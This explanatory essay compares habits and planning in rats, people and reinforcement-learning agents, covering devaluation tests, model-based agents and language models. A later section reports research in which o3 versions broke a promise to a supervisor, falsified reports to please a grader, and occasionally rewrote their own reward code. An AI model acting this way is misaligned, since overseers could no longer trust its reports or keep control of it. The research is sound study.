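A model-free agent that learns directly from the final reward raises the value of left to 0.6 and leaves right at 0.5. The two agents now prefer different options, although they have seen the same events.

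| What happened on the last trial | Stored values | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, money | More likely to repeat the first choice | More likely to repeat |
| Unusual screen, money | More likely to repeat | Less likely to repeat |
| Usual screen, no money | Less likely to repeat | Less likely to repeat |
| Unusual screen, no money | Less likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |

People's choices showed both patterns. They repeated rewarded choices more often, as stored values predict, but this effect also depended on whether the screen had been the usual one. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixes the two:

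value used = (*w* × planned value) + ([1 − *w*] × stored value)

The median *w* was 0.39, so planned values had a weight of 39% and stored values 61%. Individuals differed considerably, with the middle half between 0.29 and 0.59.

People also tended to repeat their first choice regardless of the outcome. The researchers treated this as a separate bias, but a habit that stores no values would produce the same behavior. If habits have no values, the 61% measures a second way of learning from reward, and the tendency to repeat choices is the actual habit.

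In the scans, activity in the ventral striatum, which many researchers had linked to model-free prediction errors, also reflected planned values, and did so more in people who planned more. One explanation is that planning helps to train the stored values. In an algorithm called Dyna, an agent uses its model of the world to generate imaginary experiences, and updates its stored values from them as if they were real. A rat with such a system could learn in its home cage that the pellets make it sick, imagine pressing the lever, and lower the stored value of pressing it before returning to the test. It would then pass the devaluation test without planning at the moment of choice.

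### Habits that look like plans

Akam and colleagues simulated the task and found that planning made almost no difference to how often an agent won. With their best settings, a planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports that planning does not improve accuracy on the original task. A person who plans very little may therefore be sensibly saving effort, and a low planning score does not show that they can't plan.

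Changing the task so that planning earns more rewards can also make the standard analysis misleading. Akam and colleagues simulated a version with 80/20 transitions and no second choice. One screen gave a reward on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, and these odds occasionally swapped. The planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%. But the standard analysis showed the planning pattern in the model-free agent too, even though that agent ignored which screen appeared.

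This happened because the agent's preferences before a trial are related to what happens on that trial. When the agent strongly prefers one option, that option is usually the better one, and the better option leads more often to money on the usual screen or to no money on the unusual one. A planner should repeat its choice after either of these events. The model-free agent also repeats its choice, but only because it already had a strong preference. Controlling for whether each choice was the better one removes the false pattern. The distortion is too small to matter much in the original task. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, likewise found that fairly small changes in design can make purely model-free agents look like planners.

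A more serious objection is that a model-free agent can appear to plan if its state includes what happened on the last trial. One of Akam's simulated agents remembered which screen it had last seen and whether it had won there, and used model-free learning to find the best first choice for each of the four combinations. It came to choose left after winning on blue and right after winning on green, but these were fixed responses to four stimuli. Rolls's reversal task is open to the same objection.

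In the original task this agent produced the planning pattern only weakly. A more sophisticated agent, which tracked which screen was currently better and had a fixed response for each possibility, behaved much like a planner in both versions. Fitting detailed models to long records of choices can distinguish this agent from a planner, if researchers include the right alternative model. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a more direct remedy, in which the usual and unusual transitions occasionally swap. After a swap, a fixed rule such as "green was rewarded, so choose right" stops working, while a planner can adjust by learning where each choice now leads.

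### Plans that look like habits

In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) argue that people who seem to combine planning with stored values may only be planning, but with a mistaken idea of the task.

They came to this view by accident. Their own account, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, describes an earlier experiment in which reward sometimes had a negative effect that neither kind of learning could explain. Suspecting that people had misunderstood the task, they replaced the abstract instructions with a story in which physical causes linked each choice to its result. People given the story behaved, on average, much more like pure planners, and the signs of model-free learning disappeared.

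Behavior based on a misunderstanding of the task can easily look like the use of stored values. Someone who believes that the first choice also affects the chance of winning on the second screen has a reason to repeat that choice after winning on an unusual screen. This person is planning from a false belief, but the analysis would count the repeated choice as evidence of stored values. False beliefs had a similar effect in Molinero and colleagues' coin experiments.

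Hare and Feher da Silva support their case with simulations and reanalyses as well as the new instructions. A good story might make people plan more, so the effect of the instructions alone does not show that people given the usual ones were planning badly. The model-free pattern has also sometimes persisted in later experiments with detailed instructions. Dezfouli and Balleine's action sequences could produce some of this pattern too, since a person who wins after a practised sequence will tend to repeat the whole sequence, whichever screen appeared between its actions.

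### Does the score predict devaluation?

If the two-step task measures goal-directed control, people who plan more in it should also respond more to devaluation. Gillan and her colleagues tested this in 2015 with two separate groups. Participants did a version of the task in which they worked for rewards, and the experimenters then devalued one of those rewards. In both groups, people whose choices had shown more planning were more likely to stop working for the devalued reward.

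This is the best reason to think the two tests have something in common. However, the link concerns planning, and a low planning score is not the same as a strong habit. The link fits de Wit and colleagues' explanation of the results from patients with OCD.

The correlation could also come from how well people understood the experiment. Someone who misunderstood the two-step task would get a low planning score, and might then also not grasp that one reward had become worthless. Repeating the study with Hare and Feher da Silva's story would help test this. If clear instructions brought nearly everyone's planning score close to the maximum, and people still differed in how they responded to devaluation, the original scores would have measured comprehension more than control.

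## Artificial agents trained by reward

Researchers can read an artificial agent's code and record everything that happens inside it, so artificial agents seem easier to study than rats, which cannot report what they have learned, or people, who may misunderstand the task. But the code only specifies how an agent learns, and most modern agents are neural networks, which can gain abilities in training that nobody programmed into them.

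In machine learning, "reward" usually means a number that a program calculates and uses to train the agent, rather than an outcome such as a food pellet. Suppose a programmer trains an agent to press a lever for simulated pellets, ends the training, and then lowers the reward for pellets from 1 to 0. Nothing inside the agent has changed, so it will keep pressing. A fair devaluation test has to let the agent learn, while the lever is out of reach, that pellets are now worthless.

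### What must change before each agent stops

What this discovery does to the agent's pressing depends on how it chooses its actions:

| Agent | What it uses to choose | What must change before it stops pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model-free policy | A trained network that turns observations into actions | The network, through further training |
| Planner with a learned reward model | A search through predicted events, plus stored values | The predicted reward and any stored value based on the old one |
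| Actor trained in imagined experience | A trained network that turns observations into actions | The reward model, and then the actor |
| Agent given its goal as an input | A trained network and a description of the goal | The goal it receives |
| Language model told in words | A trained network and the text in front of it | The text, if the model acts on it |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is frozen when its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change. Devaluing the pellets cannot affect a frozen policy if its input contains nothing about their value. Further training could change the policy, but training the network on pellets alone might not change its response to the lever.

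A planner has an advantage because it can look up the new value of the pellet. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, searches through a learned model of its environment before each move. But it cannot search indefinitely, so it uses stored values to estimate what comes after the last step it searches.

Suppose pellets to the left were once worth 4 and are now worth 1, while sugar to the right is worth 2. If the search reaches the pellets, the planner compares 1 with 2 and goes right. If the search stops short of them, the stored value for the left-hand route may still be 4, in which case the planner goes left. Such a planner can therefore pass the devaluation test close to the food and fail it further away.

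The Dreamer agents instead use their world model to generate imagined experience, which trains a separate network, the actor. The actor then responds directly to the current situation without comparing possible futures. Dreamer 4, released in 2025, still trains its policy this way. If such an agent learns that pellets are worthless but its actor gets no further training, it will keep pressing for them. More training on imagined experience could correct the actor without any real presses, as it corrects stored values in Dyna.

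### When the reward changes in only one place

Experiments suggest that even further practice may not be enough. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, used a test modelled on the neuroscience experiments. It has two main phases:

1. The agent learns an environment with two end points. Reaching the first earns 4, and reaching the second earns 2, so from most places it should head for the first.
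2. The first end point now earns only 1. The agent starts every training episode in a small zone around this end point and cannot leave the zone. The researchers regularly pause learning and test the agent from starting points all over the environment.

The agent should now head for the second end point from everywhere outside the zone. It has no recent experience of those places, so it must combine the new reward with what it already knows about the routes.

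The researchers first compared four simple agents in a small grid. Three of them learned a model of the environment, and all three did about equally well in the first phase. Only one adapted in the second:

| Agent | How it learns | Adapted to the new reward? |
|---|---|---|
| One-step model, random updates | Predicts one step ahead and revises the value of a randomly chosen place | Yes |
| One-step model, local updates | Predicts one step ahead and revises the value of its present place | No |
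| Two-step model, random updates | Predicts two steps ahead and revises the value of a randomly chosen place | No |
| Model-free | Stores values for actions | No |

The agent with local updates failed because it spent the second phase in the zone and so never revised its values for places outside it. Wan and colleagues think a similar weakness partly explains why MuZero failed an earlier version of the test.

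The two-step agent had a different problem. It predicted where it would be after two steps from its first action alone, so its predictions assumed that it would take the second step as it had during training. Those predictions still described an agent heading for the first end point. (The successor representation has a similar weakness.)

The two unsuccessful model-based agents even earned less than the model-free one. The model-free agent kept going to the first end point and collected a reward of 1 each time, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

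Wan and colleagues then tested DreamerV2 and a related planner, PlaNet, on controlling a simulated two-jointed arm from images. Both adapted poorly. Two years later, *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reported the same failure in standard versions of PlaNet and Dreamer.

Part of the problem is that these agents train repeatedly on stored records of past events. If they keep the old records, some examples show the first end point earning 4 and others 1. Deleting all the old records makes their networks gradually forget the rest of the environment. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes deleting only old records that resemble the new experience, which helped both PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapt.

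In this test, the agents keep practising the last few steps towards the devalued end point, whereas Adams and Dickinson removed the lever during devaluation in rats. If anything, this should make the agents' task easier. Their failures show that having a world model during training does not guarantee sensitivity to a change in reward, because the agent also has to use the new value to update every earlier choice that depends on it.

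### Agents that receive their goal as an input

Some agents can pursue a new goal without further learning. *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that can act from habit or toward a goal. It first learns habits by trial and error, with no goal in its input. Later, the researchers give it a goal, specified as something it should observe, such as the view from a certain place. The agent then searches for an internal setting, which the paper calls an "intention", that its model predicts will lead to that observation. The same network produces both habitual and goal-directed movements, so the agent can use skills from its habits to reach new goals.

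Han and colleagues distinguish a goal, which is a state to reach, from a reward, which is a number to maximise. The distinction matters for devaluation because this agent, if given the pellet as its goal, will go to the pellet even if pellets have become worthless. It stops only if whatever sets its goals responds to the change. A network can also receive a goal without using it, as did the simpler network that Moskovitz and colleagues simulated.

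A language model can receive a goal, or news about an outcome, in ordinary words. If the text says that pellets are now poisonous, the model can choose something else without any change to its weights.

Old instructions can still have an effect. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language models, had models manage an investment portfolio with goals such as maximising profit or minimising the companies' emissions. In some runs the goal switched. At the end, models that had drifted from their assigned goal nearly always described their goal as a mixture of the two, and only GPT-4o mini ever gave the competing goal alone. This suggests that the earlier goal had not simply disappeared, although a model's description of its goal may not match what it does.

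Tests of "goal-directedness" in language models usually don't measure whether a model stops working for an outcome that has lost its value. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions devaluation as a test used with people, but it measures whether models make full use of their abilities on a task. A model could score very well on that measure and still keep working for a devalued outcome.

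### A model-free agent that plans

An agent's training method does not determine how it will choose. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network with memory on the two-step task, using model-free learning. They then froze its weights, so that only its memory of recent trials could change, and its choices still showed the planning pattern. However, simulations by Akam and colleagues showed that fixed responses to remembered events can look like planning, so the network's choices alone could not show how it made them.

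In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent learned by model-free methods over 250 million moves, without being given a world model. It performed three rounds of internal computation before each move. Earlier work had found that such agents solve more puzzles when they have extra time to compute.

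The researchers counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They looked for evidence of each in turn.

They began with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. Probes given the network's activity did much better than probes given only the board. The agent's activity therefore contained information about its future moves that a simple classifier could not extract from the board alone.

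The researchers then used the probes to watch plans develop. The agent built several routes at once, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles it began with a short route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans predicted its later actions more accurately.

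These observations could still have been a by-product of some other process. To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers edited them. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They then added activity patterns from the probes that represented "never step here" along the short route and a step in the right direction at the start of the long one. In other puzzles they did the same for the route of a box. As a comparison, they added patterns of similar strength from untrained probes. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route:

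| Layer of the network edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results from the untrained probes varied widely, but the trained probes did better in every case. The researchers changed the content of a plan and the agent carried out the new plan, which is stronger evidence than a lesion usually provides.

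"Model-free" therefore describes how the agent learned, and does not rule out that it learned to plan. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

Goal-directed action also requires sensitivity to the outcome's current value, as well as planning. The Sokoban agent uses predictions about where its moves lead, which resembles Heyes and Dickinson's belief condition, but nobody devalued a target to see whether the agent would stop pushing boxes onto it. The agent may plan flexibly towards a goal fixed in its weights, in which case it would keep solving puzzles long after this had stopped bringing reward.

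### Does reward become the goal?

Many learning methods, called policy-gradient methods, store no value for an action and directly adjust how likely the agent is to take it. In simplified form, each lever press changes the agent's preference for pressing by:

learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of pressing)

If the learning rate is 0.1, the reward is 1 and the agent currently presses half the time, one press raises the preference by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the reward is 0, the preference stays the same. The reward determines the size of the change, but the agent does not need to store anything about the reward.

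In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not be about reward. He was responding to some people's assumption that an agent trained by reward must end up seeking it. Thorndike had a similar view of satisfaction.

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward signal without completing its task to completing the task without the signal. For example, an agent that gets a reward signal for eating pizza would be a reward optimizer if it would rather get the signal than eat the pizza. He later added a note limiting his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods.

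*when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and thinks that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The case is strongest for planners, which predict the reward from each action and choose the action with the highest prediction. Even a planner, though, is maximising its own prediction. If its model has only ever linked reward with pizza, it will seek pizza, and it has no reason to interfere with the reward signal unless it predicts that doing so would bring more reward.

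An agent can also learn to pursue something that merely accompanied its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example from 2022, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

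The agent still ran and jumped well, so it had not simply failed to cope with the new levels. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had produced the same behaviour, so the reward could not favour one over the other. The result shows that the coin did not control where the agent went, but not that the agent wanted to reach the end, because a habit of moving right would look the same. To tell the goal from the habit, researchers would have to change what happens at the end of the level or move the end.

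### Language models that work for the grader

Turner has since accepted that language models are a harder case for his argument. They are trained on text about reward before they are trained with reward, so they could already have a tendency to seek it, which the later training could strengthen. The question now matters in practice because companies train language models extensively with automatic graders, programs that score a model's answers.

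Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, set out to measure how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, because a model that was simply told might suspect a test and do what it thought the testers wanted. For one copy of the model, the documents described a grader that preferred one thing and company leadership that preferred the opposite. For a second copy, these preferences were reversed. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behaved, so neither copy could just imitate behaviour described in its training.

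The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in its reward training and before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often the earliest and latest versions broke the promise:

| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
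|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The results were similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report. The researchers also used choices of coding style that do not affect whether a program works, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions of the model followed the grader's supposed taste more than earlier versions did. Their responses to disagreements between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed much less. This suggests that reward training made the grader in particular more important to the model, although the increase was small or uncertain in some tasks.

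To check their method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please company leaders. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but in three of four sets of tasks it scored the user-pleasing model as leaning slightly towards the grader. The original model had leaned that way before this training, so the change in score over o3's training is more informative than any single score.

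These results are evidence that reward training can make reward one of the things a model pursues, but they don't show that o3 is a reward optimizer by Turner's definition. The promise task comes closest. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise, which meant leaving the task unfinished. But a model that cared about honesty would have done the same, and Turner's definition requires a reliable preference for reward over the task. Honesty can't explain the quotation-mark results, since neither style is more honest, but the model gives up nothing by choosing one style over the other.

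The experiment also changed what would earn the grader's approval but left the value of that approval the same, so in the terms used for rats, it is closer to a test of belief than of desire. A devaluation version could use documents saying that nobody uses the grader's scores any more and that the scores don't affect the model. A model that valued approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself, should then stop following the grader. A model that valued the score itself, or followed graders out of habit, might continue.

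Højmark and colleagues cite other evidence that does not depend on what models say about themselves. Anthropic found that its Claude Fable 5 model represents its grader internally, and that this representation grows over training. When the researchers altered the model's activity to oppose this representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. However, attempts to interfere with the reward signal itself seem rare. In an experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues, models were trained on tasks they could cheat at, and afterwards they only occasionally rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward.

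### A devaluation experiment for a language model

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation experiment for a language-model agent but have not run it. They want to know whether such an agent could help explain compulsions, which may come from unusually strong habits or from weak goal-directed control.

The experiment would have five stages:

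1. An agent earns rewards for giving certain responses to certain cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer.
2. The experimenters make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent.
3. Both copies face the cues again without feedback, so they cannot learn from the test.
4. The experimenters test whether each copy knows which response earned which outcome.
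5. They silence the pathway inside the network that links cues directly to responses, and test the agent again.

If the agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the two explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of outcomes | After silencing the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Little or none | Poor | Keeps responding |
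| Excess habit | Only the long-trained copy keeps responding | Good | Stops responding |

When setting the reward to zero, the experimenters would need to deliver the outcome without the agent giving the trained response. If the agent gave the response and earned nothing, training would weaken the response directly.

The first two predictions concern behaviour, and testing them in a language model raises a problem that does not arise with rats, because the model's training text includes descriptions of habits, devaluation experiments and people who cannot stop a practised action. A model with a long record of practice might keep responding because such stories usually continue that way, even if practice has not built a habit in its network.

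Schulz and Scheuber show how serious this problem can be using an earlier study. In that study, the language model GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower again after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked models from other developers to predict how a person who read the same texts would score, and three correctly predicted the size of both the rise and the fall. The original result could therefore reflect either an anxiety-like state or a plausible continuation of the text.

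One proposed control for the devaluation experiment is a "told copy", an otherwise identical agent that reads a description of the trained agent's history but does not go through the training. If the copy behaves like the trained agent, reading about the training was enough to produce the behavior. If it does not, the training had some further effect, provided the copy has shown on another task that it can use such descriptions.

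Silencing the pathway is the most informative step because it changes the network but not the text, so any change in the agent's responses must come from the network. This resembles switching off the dorsolateral striatum in a rat that has already formed a habit. The experimenters should also check that the agent still responds for an outcome that has kept its value, since silencing could stop it from responding at all.

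This step is possible only if researchers can separate the habit pathway from the rest of the network, and in an ordinary language model they may not be able to. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, describe an agent built with separate parts. It gives each possible action a score:

(goal weight × expected value) + (habit weight × habit strength)

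Suppose the agent gives value a weight of 0.4 and habit a weight of 0.6, and has a habit of making coffee with a strength of 0.8. The coffee has gone stale, so its value is 0, while tea has a value of 1 and the agent has no habit of making it. Coffee scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and tea scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the agent makes coffee. If the experimenters silence the habit part, coffee scores 0 and the agent makes tea.

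This agent would be easy to silence, but researchers could not run the rest of the test on it. Bao and colleagues drew its habits from a list of 571 that they compiled from research on people, and used a language model to assign their strengths. Because the agent did not learn these habits through reward, researchers cannot compare the effects of brief and long training. Schulz and Scheuber's experiment requires an agent that learns its habits from the consequences of its own actions and keeps them in a part of the network that researchers can find.
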